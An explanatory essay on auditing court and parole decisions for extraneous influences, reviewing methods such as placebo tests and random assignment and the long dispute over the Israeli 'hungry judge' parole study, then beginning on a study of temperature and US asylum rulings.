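# Using AI to audit human decisions for hidden extraneous influences

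## What an audit of human decisions looks for

Courts, parole boards, immigration offices and police forces keep records of their officials' decisions. An audit of human decisions is a systematic search of those records, by people, statistical models or both, for errors and extraneous influences. An extraneous influence is something that changes a decision even though the rules give it no weight, such as the hour of the hearing or the weather. The best-known example comes from Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso's *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), which linked Israeli parole rulings to the judges' meal breaks.

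Researchers have compared judges in this way for about a century. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) describes a 1932 study of New Jersey trial judges who received defendants by chance. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7 percent of those convicted, and the most lenient imprisoned 33.6 percent. Since then, the records have grown, and the tools for searching them now include language models that write and run their own analyses.

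The usual method, as the consultancy Oxera (2020) describes it, is to build a model that predicts the decision from many relevant factors, then test whether an irrelevant factor still improves the prediction. If it does, Oxera concludes that more went into the decision than the bare facts. That inference is the main difficulty, because the prediction can also improve due to an artifact, which is a pattern in the records that looks like an influence on the decision maker but has another cause.

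### Discretion, noise and plain error

The law intends some disagreement between officials. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, sort the information that reaches a judge into recorded facts (X), such as age and prior convictions; case-specific facts that never enter the database (U), such as expressions of remorse; and irrelevant or barely informative cues (ε), such as fatigue. The judge's prediction about a defendant draws on all three, so they write it as g(X, U, ε). An auditor usually has only X and the decision, and so can't tell U from ε, since either can make two cases with identical records come out differently. The two are hard to separate even in the courtroom, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put remorse under U and demeanour under ε, and a judge reads both from the defendant's face.

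Two judges with the same information may still decide differently, because the law often leaves a trade-off to them. Chyn and colleagues model a bail judge who loses *a* by releasing someone who then offends or misses trial, loses *b* by jailing someone who would have done neither, and gains *c* by jailing someone who would have done either. This judge does best to detain whenever the probability of misconduct is at least b/(a + b + c). If *c* is zero, a judge who thinks a wrongful release is three times as bad as a wrongful detention (a = 3, b = 1) detains at a risk of 25 percent or more, while a judge who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad detains at 50 percent or more. The first judge would jail a defendant with a 40 percent risk and the second would release the same defendant, even though nothing extraneous influenced either decision.

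Random inconsistency is harder to defend. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called it noise. In Nesterak's interview with him, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, he defined bias as the average of people's errors and noise as their variability. Mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Econlib's review of the book Kahneman co-wrote on noise cites a 1977 survey in which 47 judges recommended sentences for the same burglary that ranged from thirty days to five years. Noise is a property of the whole set of sentences, so no single sentence can be identified as the noisy one.

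Unlike noise, an extraneous influence has a cause that an auditor can name, but the two overlap. Kahneman and his co-authors call variation within one person's judgments "occasion noise". A judge who grows harsher late in the day will seem erratic to an auditor who doesn't know when each decision was made. If the data include the hour, the auditor can trace part of that noise to the time of day, which is an extraneous influence.

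Kahneman advises organisations that want to measure their noise to begin with a "noise audit", in which they give the same realistic problem to staff who do the same job and look at how much the answers vary. At one insurance company, executives expected underwriters' answers to vary by about 10 percent, but they varied by 55 percent. A noise audit has a great advantage over a search of old records because everyone judges the same case, so differences between cases cannot explain the variation.

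Plain error is the easiest kind of fault to recognise. Bushway, Owens and Piehl report in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* that ten percent of the recommended sentences on Maryland's guideline worksheets contained calculation errors. An official who adds up a worksheet wrongly has not given weight to anything improper, and a colleague can prove the mistake by redoing the sum on that one sheet.

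### One court, 200 cases

A hypothetical court rules on 200 applications for release, 100 in the morning and 100 in the afternoon. It grants 60 of the morning applications and 40 of the afternoon ones, a fall of 20 percentage points. Eighty of the applications are strong and 120 are weak.

The judge may get tired, or may be equally strict all day while the clerk lists the weaker cases last. The table gives the number of applications granted under each explanation.

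| | Strong, morning | Weak, morning | Strong, afternoon | Weak, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired judge | 36 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 12 of 60 |
| Weak cases last | 48 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 |

Both judges grant 60 applications in the morning and 40 in the afternoon. Over the whole day, each grants 64 strong applications and 36 weak ones. But the tired judge's grant rate falls from 90 to 70 percent for strong applications and from 40 to 20 percent for weak ones, while the steady judge grants 80 percent of strong applications and 30 percent of weak ones at any hour. The steady judge grants fewer applications in the afternoon entirely because of case ordering, the sequence in which cases reach a decision maker, which may depend on the cases themselves.

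Case ordering can create confounding, in which a third factor affects both the suspected influence and the decision, and so produces a link between them. Suppose that lawyers mostly take strong cases and that the clerk calls represented applicants first. Represented applicants then have earlier hearings and a better chance of release, so the hour seems to affect decisions even if it doesn't. If the auditor knows which applications were strong, they can compare applications of similar strength, and the steady judge's 20-point difference shrinks to zero. This comparison requires a record of each application's strength, however good the model is.

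A different mechanism doesn't depend on the clerk. Suppose 250 people applied, but a duty lawyer who sits in the building until noon persuaded 50 morning applicants with hopeless cases to withdraw. The court keeps no record of withdrawn applications, so the file still holds 200 cases and still has the 20-point fall. If the missing 50 were counted as refusals, the morning rate would be 60 out of 150, or 40 percent, the same as the afternoon rate. This distortion is called selection, and it arises when the cases or outcomes in the data are not representative of all of them.

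An auditor who knew about the 50 withdrawals but not their merits could only set limits on the true fall in the rate. Thorley (2019), in *Essays on Courts, Randomization, and Experiments*, describes the most conservative method, which fills in every missing outcome first with the worst possible value and then with the best. If all 50 would have lost, the morning rate is 40 percent; if all 50 would have won, it is 110 out of 150, or 73 percent. The true fall is therefore between 0 and 33 points. In real courts, far more cases drop out before a judge decides them. Thorley cites estimates that 90 to 95 percent of criminal cases end in a guilty plea, and points out that experienced lawyers may advise a plea more often when the judge has a harsh reputation, so harsh and lenient judges end up deciding different kinds of cases. A related problem, called selective labels, affects studies that check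 decisions against later outcomes such as reoffending, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released.

An audit also checks whether luck could explain the gap. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For the invented court, the standard error of the gap is √(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 0.07, so the interval runs from roughly 6 to 34 points. Luck alone is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. But the interval would be the same whether the judge was tired, the clerk listed weak cases last or the duty lawyer removed some of the morning's cases. With 20,000 cases instead of 200, it would narrow to about 19 to 21 points, and an auditor who had missed the clerk's habit would be more confident in the wrong explanation.

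### Random assignment and other checks

The cleanest solution is random assignment, which allocates cases to decision makers by chance so that their caseloads are alike on average. A court could assign hearing times the same way. If the invented court did this, each half of the day would get about 40 strong applications. The listing could then no longer cause a 20-point fall, though withdrawals still could, because they happen after hearing times are assigned.

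Hardly any courts schedule cases at random, but many assign judges at random, which supports a narrower kind of comparison. *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?* (Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2012) uses this approach to study sentencing. The cases of Black and white defendants differ in ways the records miss, so a raw gap in sentencing proves little. But if every judge receives a similar mix of cases, those hidden differences should produce a similar gap in every courtroom, and any variation in the gap beyond what chance would produce has to come from the judges. The method can establish that judges differ in how they treat race, but not which of them, if any, is right.

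Finding out whether a court assigns cases at random takes some persistence. Thorley surveyed the criminal courts of the 30 most populous US counties in 2014 and 2015, and 27 answered. Eleven assigned cases at random, one of them by pulling judges' names from an envelope. Seven used something close to random, typically a fixed rotation, and nine used a method that could be related to the outcome, such as geography or the judges' calendars. Officials often told Thorley that their system was random, but further questions showed that they meant arbitrary. All eleven courts that did assign at random still had judges who specialised in certain kinds of case.

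Researchers use a balance test to check whether decision-makers had similar caseloads before they made any decisions. Chyn and colleagues ran one on 91,282 bail cases heard by 146 judges in Miami-Dade County, Florida. The characteristics of defendants and their cases predicted who was released, as one would expect, but did not significantly predict whether a defendant was assigned a lenient or a strict judge. This is the expected result when cases are assigned by chance.

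Balance tests can miss real differences and raise false alarms. They cover only what was recorded, so they could miss a difference in the skill of the defence lawyers. J-PAL's *Why common balance tests are over-indicating imbalance in randomization* presents work by Kerwin, Rostom and Sterck showing that the standard tests report imbalance too often even in proper randomised trials. If a test finds an imbalance, Thorley advises looking further into how the court assigns its cases, and that advice seems right.

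The Miami-Dade judges did not all work the same days, years or courts, so Chyn and colleagues added fixed effects, which are regression terms that absorb every stable difference between groups. Each group was a combination of court, year and day of the week, so the analysis compared only judges who could have drawn the same shift. In the invented court, fixed effects for judges would help if a lenient judge sat more often in the morning and a strict one more often in the afternoon, because each judge's afternoons would be compared only with that judge's own mornings. They would not remove the effect of a clerk listing weak cases last in every judge's day.

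Finer groups also reduce the amount of usable data. *How Eviction Court Governs* (2026) looked for groups of hearings in Philadelphia within which the choice of judge was as good as random. Narrower groups improved the balance between caseloads, but the selected design could use only 28.6 percent of eligible cases, and the paper still advises caution about treating the assignment as random.

A placebo test checks whether an analysis finds an effect where none is possible. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) describes the most common form, in which the researcher replaces the real outcome with one that the suspected cause cannot have affected and checks that the estimate is close to zero. In the invented court, the strength of an application is a good substitute outcome, since an afternoon hearing cannot change an existing prison record. With the tired judge, 40 percent of applications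 are strong in both halves of the day, so the test finds no effect. With the weak cases last, the share drops from 60 percent in the morning to 20 percent in the afternoon, and the analysis wrongly finds that afternoon hearings reduce the share of strong applications by 40 percentage points. Studies of weather can instead test the next day's temperature, which cannot affect today's decisions. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) claims only that an effect where none should exist casts doubt on what the main result represents. Passing a placebo test is less informative than failing one, because the test can catch only flaws that would affect the chosen substitute.

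### Four jobs for a machine

People want to use AI for these audits mainly because there are too many records to read. One group of economists examined about five million criminal cases to test whether Indian judges favour defendants of their own sex or religion. At ten minutes a file, one person would need more than 400 working years to read them all.

The court records in that Indian study gave names but not religion, so the researchers trained a program to infer religion from the names. Programs can similarly turn a written opinion or a photograph into a numerical measure for use in a regression. People still choose the question and the method, and they can check the program's output against a sample they have coded by hand.

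An audit can also search for patterns without starting from a list of suspected influences. In a North Carolina study, researchers let an algorithm search photographs of arrested people for anything that predicted whether a judge would detain them, and it found facial features that nobody had thought to list. However, a program that tests hundreds of possible influences will find some that match the decisions only by chance.

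An AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task in many steps, can do the whole analysis by writing and running its own code. Experiments that use AI agents as analysts matter because an analyst makes dozens of defensible choices about which cases to drop and which factors to control for, and these choices can change the conclusion drawn from the same data. This is called analytic flexibility, and it affects human analysts too. One way to test any analyst, human or machine, is to plant a known influence in real or simulated records, for instance by changing ten afternoon grants to refusals, and see whether the audit finds it.

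The remaining job is to flag single decisions, which systems in Chinese courts and in New York policing already do. This requires stronger evidence than the other jobs. The tired judge granted 40 of the afternoon applications but would have granted 60 if rested. Twenty people were refused because of fatigue, but nothing in the file shows which of the 60 refused applicants they were. A program can flag a refusal as unusual given the recorded facts, but a legitimate fact that nobody recorded may explain it.

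Some judges would like such a tool for their own use. In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a US magistrate judge, proposes software that would review a judge's earlier decisions and point out, for example, inconsistent reasoning across similar cases. She wants the software to phrase its observations as questions because they are themselves imperfect judgments. She would also bar anyone from mining the stored material to build profiles of how judges decide.

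## Israeli parole rulings and meal breaks

Two Israeli parole boards are a real example of the invented court's puzzle, in which either a judge tires or somebody lists the weaker cases last. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* covers 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The boards served four prisons and handled about 40 percent of the country's parole requests. A criminologist and a social worker sat with and advised each judge, who spent about six minutes on a case. Most rulings (78 percent) were on parole itself, and the rest were on smaller requests, such as permission to remove a tracking device.

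The judges stopped each day for a late-morning snack and for lunch, which split the day into three sessions. At the start of the day and after each break, they ruled for the prisoner about 65 percent of the time. That share fell almost to zero by the end of each session. Overall, they granted 36 percent of requests.

Some of the researchers' choices in preparing the data became important later. They counted postponements as refusals, and these made up almost half of the total refusals. They left out about five cases a day that the prosecutor and the defence had already agreed on, because the judge approved all of them. They also plotted only the first 95 percent of the rulings from each session, since few sessions ran long enough to fill the later positions. According to their supplement, the fall is about 45 percentage points instead of 65 if the plot stops at 80 percent.

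To check whether differences between prisoners explained the fall, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. They used fixed effects for judges and controlled for the severity of the crime, months served, previous imprisonments, rehabilitation plans, sex and ethnicity. Some versions also included the share of favourable rulings so far that day, in case judges had a daily quota. Previous imprisonments and rehabilitation plans predicted the rulings, but ethnicity did not. After these controls, early cases still generally did better than later ones. In the simplest model, six of the nine opening positions (the first three in each session) had a statistically significant advantage.

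The researchers proposed mental depletion as the explanation, the theory that making decisions uses up a limited mental resource. A depleted judge would fall back on the easiest ruling, which is to leave the prisoner where he is. Refusals did look easier, since they took 5.2 minutes on average against 7.4 for favourable rulings, and the written versions were about half as long. But depletion was a conjecture, because the researchers had no measure of the judges' mental state and could not separate the effects of food, rest and mood. The finding's popular name, the "hungry judge" effect, therefore implies a more specific cause than the study established.

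The study's inference depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their strength. It gives several reasons to believe this. The judge chose when to take a break but did not know what the next case was, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings. None of the 23 lawyers surveyed named a case's position in the order as a factor in rulings. Sixteen board members read three descriptions of how rulings might vary over a session, and none picked the one that matched the data.

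The researchers also compared the first three prisoners in each session with the last three. The two groups had almost the same number of previous imprisonments on average (1.91 and 1.95) and were equally likely to have a rehabilitation plan. The early group had committed slightly more serious crimes, which should have made parole less likely. But the comparison did not include whether the prisoners had lawyers.

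### Prisoners without lawyers

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard challenged the assumption about case order in a letter to the journal that had published the study. They re-examined the data, gathered 227 more decisions and interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge. Chatziathanasiou (2022) recounts in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that they learned a board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and start on another prison afterward. Within a session, prisoners without lawyers usually went last. They accounted for about a third of the cases and won 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with lawyers.

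This is the kind of case ordering that the invented court's clerk used. Suppose a session has twelve cases, eight with lawyers and four without, and the four always go last. If fatigue makes no difference, the judge grants 35 percent of requests in the first eight positions and 15 percent in the last four. This 20-point fall is the largest that the ordering can produce, because any mixing of the two groups makes it smaller. The rate would also stay level and then drop once, whereas the real rate started much higher and declined throughout the session.

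Something else must therefore raise the rate of favorable rulings in the first cases to about 30 points above the average for represented prisoners, and lower it in the last cases to well below the average for unrepresented ones. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their best cases first. That would make the rate fall faster, but the sorting would have to be extreme to explain the high starting rate. If the rate for represented prisoners started at 65 percent and fell steadily, it would have to reach about 5 percent by the eighth case to average 35 percent. Grouping cases by prison could make the rate higher in one session than in another, but would not by itself make it fall within every session.

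Danziger and colleagues defended their conclusion in a published reply. They denied that case order depended on the prison, although they had data on the prison of origin for only five of the 50 days. They also argued that too few lawyers had several clients for this to matter. Most importantly, case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings after they added legal representation to their regressions. But as Chatziathanasiou points out, they did not report whether the effect became smaller, which would have shown how much of the fall in favorable rulings came from the lawyers. They had also originally written that a case's position depended on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived, which cannot explain the position of prisoners without lawyers.

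Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), a team that includes two of the three original researchers, analysed a new dataset from the same setting in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. It covers 804 parole rulings made on 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008. The grant rate fell from about 60 percent early in a session to about 30 percent late in it. After controls, each later position lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points (standard error 0.32), so appearing ten places later lowered it by about 14 points.

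The new data confirm part of the objection. Meier and colleagues checked twelve characteristics, and eleven did not vary significantly with position in the session, but prisoners who appeared later were less likely to have a lawyer. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have one than the rest. After controls, prisoners with a lawyer were 18 percentage points more likely to get parole. Multiplying these two figures suggests that representation accounts for about 3 points of the difference in parole rates between the first three cases and the others.

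The slope is 1.38 points per position after controlling for whether the prisoner had a lawyer. A slope remained when the researchers reweighted the cases so that prisoners heard early and late had lawyers equally often, and they found similar results for prisoners with and without lawyers. They calculated that unrecorded differences between prisoners would have to matter about three times as much as the recorded ones to account for the whole slope.

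It is harder to establish whether the order was otherwise random. Officials told the team that the Israel Prison Service set it randomly in those years, and that late vans and lawyers sometimes changed it. But a random order would not have left the prisoners without lawyers concentrated towards the end, and the officials may have meant only that the order was arbitrary, as many respondents did in Thorley's survey. In a placebo test, Meier and colleagues shuffled the positions 500 times and found that the real order had a far larger effect than the shuffled ones. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the test provides little evidence about case ordering, because shuffling breaks the link between position and case strength as well as any link between position and fatigue.

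The 2025 paper is still the best evidence that lawyers don't fully explain the fall. The researchers have a stake in the answer beyond the earlier dispute, because they mainly want to use a prisoner's position to estimate how early release affects reoffending. That method works only if position is close to random. Even by their estimates, the fall is about half the size of the one in the original study.

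### A simulated judge who never tires

Glöckner (2016) showed in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that the timing of breaks, like the ordering of cases, could produce a falling grant rate even if a judge were equally strict all day. This could happen even if the cases arrived in random order. His argument relies on favourable rulings having taken about two minutes longer than refusals.

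Glöckner wrote a short program that created 10,000 cases in random order. It marked 36 percent to be granted and the rest to be refused, matching the real totals. Case lengths varied randomly around the real averages of 7.37 minutes for grants and 5.21 minutes for refusals. The simulated judge took the cases in order in 60-minute sessions, ending a session early if the next case would have run over the limit and starting the next session with that case. Because the program had fixed every outcome in advance, neither hunger nor fatigue could change a ruling.

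The grant rate still fell steeply within each session, because cases that end in a grant are less likely to fit in the time left. When the judge has five minutes left, only 12 percent of those cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46 percent of cases that end in a refusal. Out of 100 waiting cases, about 4 of the 36 grants and 29 of the 64 refusals would fit. The judge therefore grants about 13 percent of the cases that can still go ahead, even though the overall rate is 36 percent.

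Judges are especially likely to have little time left for cases late in a session. Eleven refusals take about 57 minutes and eleven grants about 81, so a judge who reaches a twelfth case within the hour usually has time only for a very short one. The cases that don't fit tend to be long, and so tend to be grants. They move to the start of the next session and raise the grant rate there to about 45 percent. The grant rate therefore falls within each session and recovers after each break, without any change in how the judge decides.

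The simulated lengths varied less than the real ones, so length predicted the outcome better in the simulation than in court. However, a second version with a wider, more realistic spread gave similar results.

The more serious difficulty is that the judge has to know roughly how long the next case will take. Glöckner suggested that the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer might be enough of a clue, but the original researchers had said judges knew nothing about the next case. He therefore also simulated a judge with no foresight, who stops after the case that runs past the limit. The fall disappeared when he used all the data, but it returned, at about 15 points, when he dropped the last 5 percent of rulings in each session, as the original researchers had done for their plot, and made each ruling slightly similar to the previous one. A long case is more likely to be the one that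 crosses the limit, so cutting off the end of each session removes more grants than refusals.

Taking both versions together, Glöckner estimated that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points, or about a quarter to two-thirds of the original fall. He said it could not explain everything, including why the rate was also about 65 percent at the start of the day, when the judge had no long case to carry over from an earlier session. He thought the ordering of cases by legal representation and a real effect of fatigue might each explain some of the remainder.

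The simulation predicts that if judges put off long cases until after a break, sessions will open with longer cases than they end with. Meier and colleagues found no such pattern in their newer data, where case length changed by 0.04 minutes with each later position in the session (standard error 0.16). The fall in grants also remained when they removed the last case of every session, or everything in the last five minutes. It was smaller but still substantial when they removed either the first three or the last three cases. Time management therefore looks like a poor explanation for the 2025 result. It may still have inflated the 2011 result, since the original plot, unlike the later analysis, left out the end of each session.

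### The depletion theory and the size of the effect

The depletion theory predicts more than a falling grant rate. If granting parole takes more mental effort than refusing it, a judge who has just granted several requests should be more depleted than one who has refused them, and so less likely to grant the next. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta tested this in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion* (2019), using the original data, which they obtained from Levav.

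They reproduced the fall within sessions and the recovery after breaks. But judges who had granted more requests in a session were more likely to grant the next one. In their main model, each additional case cut the odds of a favourable ruling by about a third, while each earlier grant raised those odds by about 43 percent. The original paper had reported the same tendency in its test for quotas but did not mention that it counted against depletion.

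Differences between judges might have created a false appearance of the positive link, so Daljord and colleagues estimated a separate pattern for each judge. This roughly halved the average link but did not reverse it. Two of the eight judges clearly contradicted the theory, and only one could be said to fit all of its predictions. Another judge showed hardly any change over a session. With so few rulings per judge, most of the individual results were inconclusive.

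This test of why the rate fell assumes that the cases came in random order. It is evidence against the idea that judges refuse parole to save effort. The result could still fit a more general kind of fatigue, in which every decision is tiring whatever its outcome. It could also fit some forms of case ordering, since similar cases arriving together would be expected to produce runs of similar rulings.

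Another objection, which doesn't depend on Israeli procedure, concerns the size of the effect. Glöckner calculated it as Cohen's d, which psychologists use to compare studies and which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. When the success rate falls from 65 to 5 percent, the odds of success fall from 0.65/0.35 to 0.05/0.95, a factor of about 35. The standard conversion multiplies the natural logarithm of that factor by √3/π, which gives a d of 1.96. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.

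In the blog post *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (2017), the psychologist Daniel Lakens argued that no mental process could be that strong. A d of 2 is about the size of the height difference between 21-year-old men and women in the Netherlands, 13 centimetres. If hunger impaired people this much, he wrote, everyone would already know, and societies would have banned driving before lunch. He looked for comparable effects in a large review of social psychology and found mostly near-tautologies, such as that juries tend to reach the verdict most jurors favoured at the start (d = 1.62). He concluded that the parole finding should be dismissed unless someone could show how such an effect was possible.

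Laboratory research on depletion supports Glöckner's scepticism. He cites an analysis that put the average effect between −0.10 and 0.25 after correcting for unpublished results, and a replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants that found an effect of 0.04. Courtrooms may tire people more than a short laboratory task does.

Lakens's argument gives good reason to doubt that fatigue caused the whole fall, but it does not show that fatigue had no effect. The d of 1.96 compares the two ends of a plot, and the low end is based on few cases. In the first 80 percent of each session, the rate falls from about 65 to 20 percent, which the same conversion turns into a d of 1.1. In the 2025 data, the rate falls from 60 to 30 percent, which gives a d of about 0.7. These effects are still large for fatigue, but no longer unprecedented.

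The limit Lakens describes applies only to psychological causes. Administrative causes, such as a court hearing all its hopeless cases in the last hour, can easily produce a d of 2 or more. An auditor who finds that a seemingly trivial influence has a huge effect should therefore ask early how the cases reached the judge.

### Tests in other courts and clinics

*Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022), the largest comparable study of judges, examined 96,318 arraignments in an unnamed US city between 2010 and 2015. At an arraignment, the first hearing after an arrest, these judges either released the defendant unconditionally or, if not, usually set bail. All 41 judges had handled at least 500 arraignments. The court had fixed meal times, with lunch at 1pm and dinner at 9:15pm, so judges could not normally choose to break before a long case the way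 Glöckner's simulated judge did.

Release rates in the raw data dropped by almost 20 percentage points between 9am and 11am, which could easily have become another famous finding. But the mix of cases also changed over the day, including the share of felonies and the type of defence lawyer. Nobody had planned this change. The court had to arraign people within 24 hours and generally heard them in the order of their arrests, so the hour of the hearing depended largely on the hour of the arrest.

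Shroff and Vamvourellis adjusted for these differences with a method that combines two models, one predicting when a case comes up and the other predicting the ruling. The method gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct, provided that the data include every relevant difference between cases. After the adjustment, release rates fell by about 6 points both between 10am and 1pm and between 6pm and 9:15pm. They did not fall in the sessions after lunch and after dinner.

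The meal breaks gave a cleaner test. Defendants heard just before lunch were much like those heard just after it, because small delays decided who fell on which side of the break. If food and rest restored the judges, release rates should have jumped after lunch. The researchers compared the half hours before and after the break and found a rise of 0.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 3. That is hard to reconcile with a recovery of around 65 points. Judges also did not become more likely to go along with the prosecutor's request as a session went on, as one would expect if agreeing were the easy option for a tired judge.

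The study covers only cases that continued after the arraignment, so it leaves out dismissals and guilty pleas, which fatigue might also affect. Unrecorded differences between morning and evening defendants could also hide a real effect or create a false one, although cancelling out an effect in both flat sessions would take some coincidence.

The falls are easier to compare when converted to the same scale. For the American court, the calculation uses a 6-point fall, from 61 to 55 percent, centred on the overall release rate of 58 percent.

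| Source | Fall in favourable rulings within a session | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, first 95 percent of each session | 65 to 5 percent | 1.96 |
| The same study, first 80 percent | 65 to 20 percent | 1.1 |
| Meier and colleagues | 60 to 30 percent | 0.7 |
| Shroff and Vamvourellis, sessions before meals | 61 to 55 percent | 0.14 |
| The same study, sessions after meals | No fall | About 0 |

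The Israeli rows show raw rates and the American ones show adjusted rates, so part of the difference comes from the method. The judges also had different work, since parole judges rule on prisoners near the end of a sentence and arraignment judges on people arrested a day earlier. Even so, the pattern suggests that the effect shrinks when studies have more cases and better information about them. This is common in psychology, where effects are on average about twice as large in first reports as in replications, according to research that Glöckner cites.

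Results from smaller courts are mixed. Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, used every traffic case heard in Pulaski County, Arkansas, in 2019 and 2020. Judges were less likely to dismiss charges at the end of a session than at the beginning at arraignments, but not at trials. They interpret this as evidence that fatigue matters in some settings and not in others. They may be right, but the same difference would also appear if only the arraignments were heard in an order that depended on the cases. Hemrajani and Hobert note that most American courts don't record the time of each hearing, which helps explain why so few people have tested the idea there.

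Shroff and Vamvourellis describe a study of 284 New Jersey bail cases that found some signs of fatigue in the amount of bail and in how much judges engaged with defendants, but none in how often judges departed from the prosecutor's recommendation. Meier and colleagues acknowledge the opposite trend in an asylum court where judges heard up to five cases a day, with earlier applicants less likely to succeed.

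There are more studies of decision fatigue in medicine than in law. Several found that clinicians order fewer cancer screenings and prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics as the day goes on. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) object that most of this evidence comes from researchers looking back through records for sequential patterns, without committing to a hypothesis in advance or defining fatigue precisely. They tested the judgments of staff at a national telephone line that gives medical advice and decides how urgently callers need care, and found no evidence of decision fatigue.

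This evidence does not prove that judges and nurses decide equally well at every hour. Small effects may exist in some places, possibly including the Israeli boards. But the original 65-point effect has not been found anywhere else, and newer records from the same boards show an effect about half as large.

### The study as an argument for AI

The parole study has long been cited outside psychology. Google Scholar listed 1,415 citations by October 2021, according to the legal scholar Chatziathanasiou, who objects to its use in defending software that predicts crime or reoffending. When critics warn that such software may be biased, defenders often answer that human judges are biased too, and cite the "hungry judge" finding as proof. He found this argument in academic articles, policy papers and opinion pieces. In a 2017 essay, for instance, the economist Jennifer Doleac cited harsher decisions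 before lunch as a reason to bring machine learning into criminal justice.

Chatziathanasiou objects to this for two reasons. First, it distorts the comparison between people and machines. If judges denied people parole because they had not yet eaten, almost any software would look like an improvement, and its risks would seem acceptable. He calls this "problem gerrymandering", meaning choosing the facts that define a problem so that a favoured solution looks necessary. Second, courts depend on public trust, which exaggerated claims about judges can damage. Far-right politicians in Germany have already used the study to call for less money for judges and harsher sentences for criminals.

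He also explains why lawyers believed the study so readily. It appeared in a prestigious journal, and Daniel Kahneman edited it for the journal and described it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Legal scholars usually have to rely on such signals because few are trained to notice when an effect is implausibly large. The result also fit the old joke that justice depends on what the judge had for breakfast.

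Chatziathanasiou's conclusion that "there is no 'hungry judge' effect" is stronger than his evidence. Glöckner's simulation shows that a rational judge could produce much of the pattern, but not that these judges did, and the 2025 data count against that explanation. Chatziathanasiou's policy advice doesn't depend on the effect being zero, though. He asks for replications or reviews of several studies before anyone changes the law, and the later tests don't support the effect consistently enough to justify such a change.

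Writers on AI still differ in how carefully they cite the study. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), on language models in law, cites Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's objection in the same footnote as the study. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025), which uses machine learning to study when salespeople should end a call, cites it simply as an example of people making worse decisions when they are tired or under pressure.

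The right remedy also depends on the cause of the fall. Meier and colleagues suggest mandatory breaks for judges, which makes sense if the judges were tired. If the fall came from hearing prisoners without lawyers last, breaks would not help those prisoners, though legal aid might. In that case, software that weighed each case as the judges did, but without tiring, would still grant fewer requests at the end of a session because the weaker cases came last.

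## Outdoor temperature and US asylum decisions

Heyes and Saberian (2019) reported in *Temperature and Decisions* that US immigration judges grant asylum less often on hot days, even though they work in air-conditioned buildings. The dispute over this finding was about whether the two researchers had matched each ruling to the right outcome, place and time. That is a more basic question than the one in the parole dispute, which was mostly about how cases reached the judges.

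Weather should be easier to study than meal breaks, because case ordering is much less of a concern. Immigration courts set hearing dates too far ahead for clerks to save the weakest cases for the hottest days. The average wait was more than a year in 2016, according to *Essays on Environmental Economics* (Saberian, 2018), a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the study.

### A regression on 207,000 cases

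The study covers 206,924 asylum cases that 266 judges in 43 cities completed between January 2000 and September 2004. By the researchers' count, the judges granted 16.4 percent of them. For each case, they took the average outdoor temperature between 6am and 4pm at a weather station near the court, and estimated this equation:

g = β₀ + β₁·temp + β₂·W + β₃·P + β₄·X + γ + Ψ + θ + ε

Here g is 1 if the judge granted asylum and 0 if not. W stands for five other weather measures (humidity, rain, wind, air pressure and cloud), P for three air pollutants, and X for the applicant's nationality and the type of application. The next three terms are fixed effects, with γ for the judge, Ψ for each combination of city and calendar month, and θ for the year and the day of the week. The error term ε covers everything else that affects the ruling.

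With the fixed effects, the regression compares June cases in Atlanta with each other, after adjusting for each judge's usual leniency. Some of those days reach 60°F and others 90°F. If this variation in temperature is as good as random, β₁ measures the effect of heat.

Heyes and Saberian estimated that an extra 10°F lowers the chance of being granted asylum by 1.075 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.274 and a 95 percent confidence interval of about −1.6 to −0.5. Judges granted asylum in 16.4 percent of cases, so this is a 6.55 percent drop relative to the average rate.

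The result passed many robustness tests, which change a choice that shouldn't matter and check whether the effect remains. Saberian lists ten other combinations of fixed effects, which gave estimates between −0.65 and −1.47. The estimate was −0.91 without the pollution measures, −1.16 without California, −1.30 on days without rain, and −1.06 without the most and least lenient tenths of judges. The result remained statistically significant with each of nine other ways of calculating the standard error.

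The result also passed its placebo tests. Temperatures from 100 days after the ruling gave an estimate of −0.24, those from 100 days before gave 0.07, and those from the most distant weather station in the mainland US gave −0.01. None was statistically significant. The previous and following days' temperatures didn't matter either. The researchers also ran a similar regression on 18,461 California parole hearings from 2012 to 2015 and found a fall of 1.56 points per 10°F (standard error 0.468).

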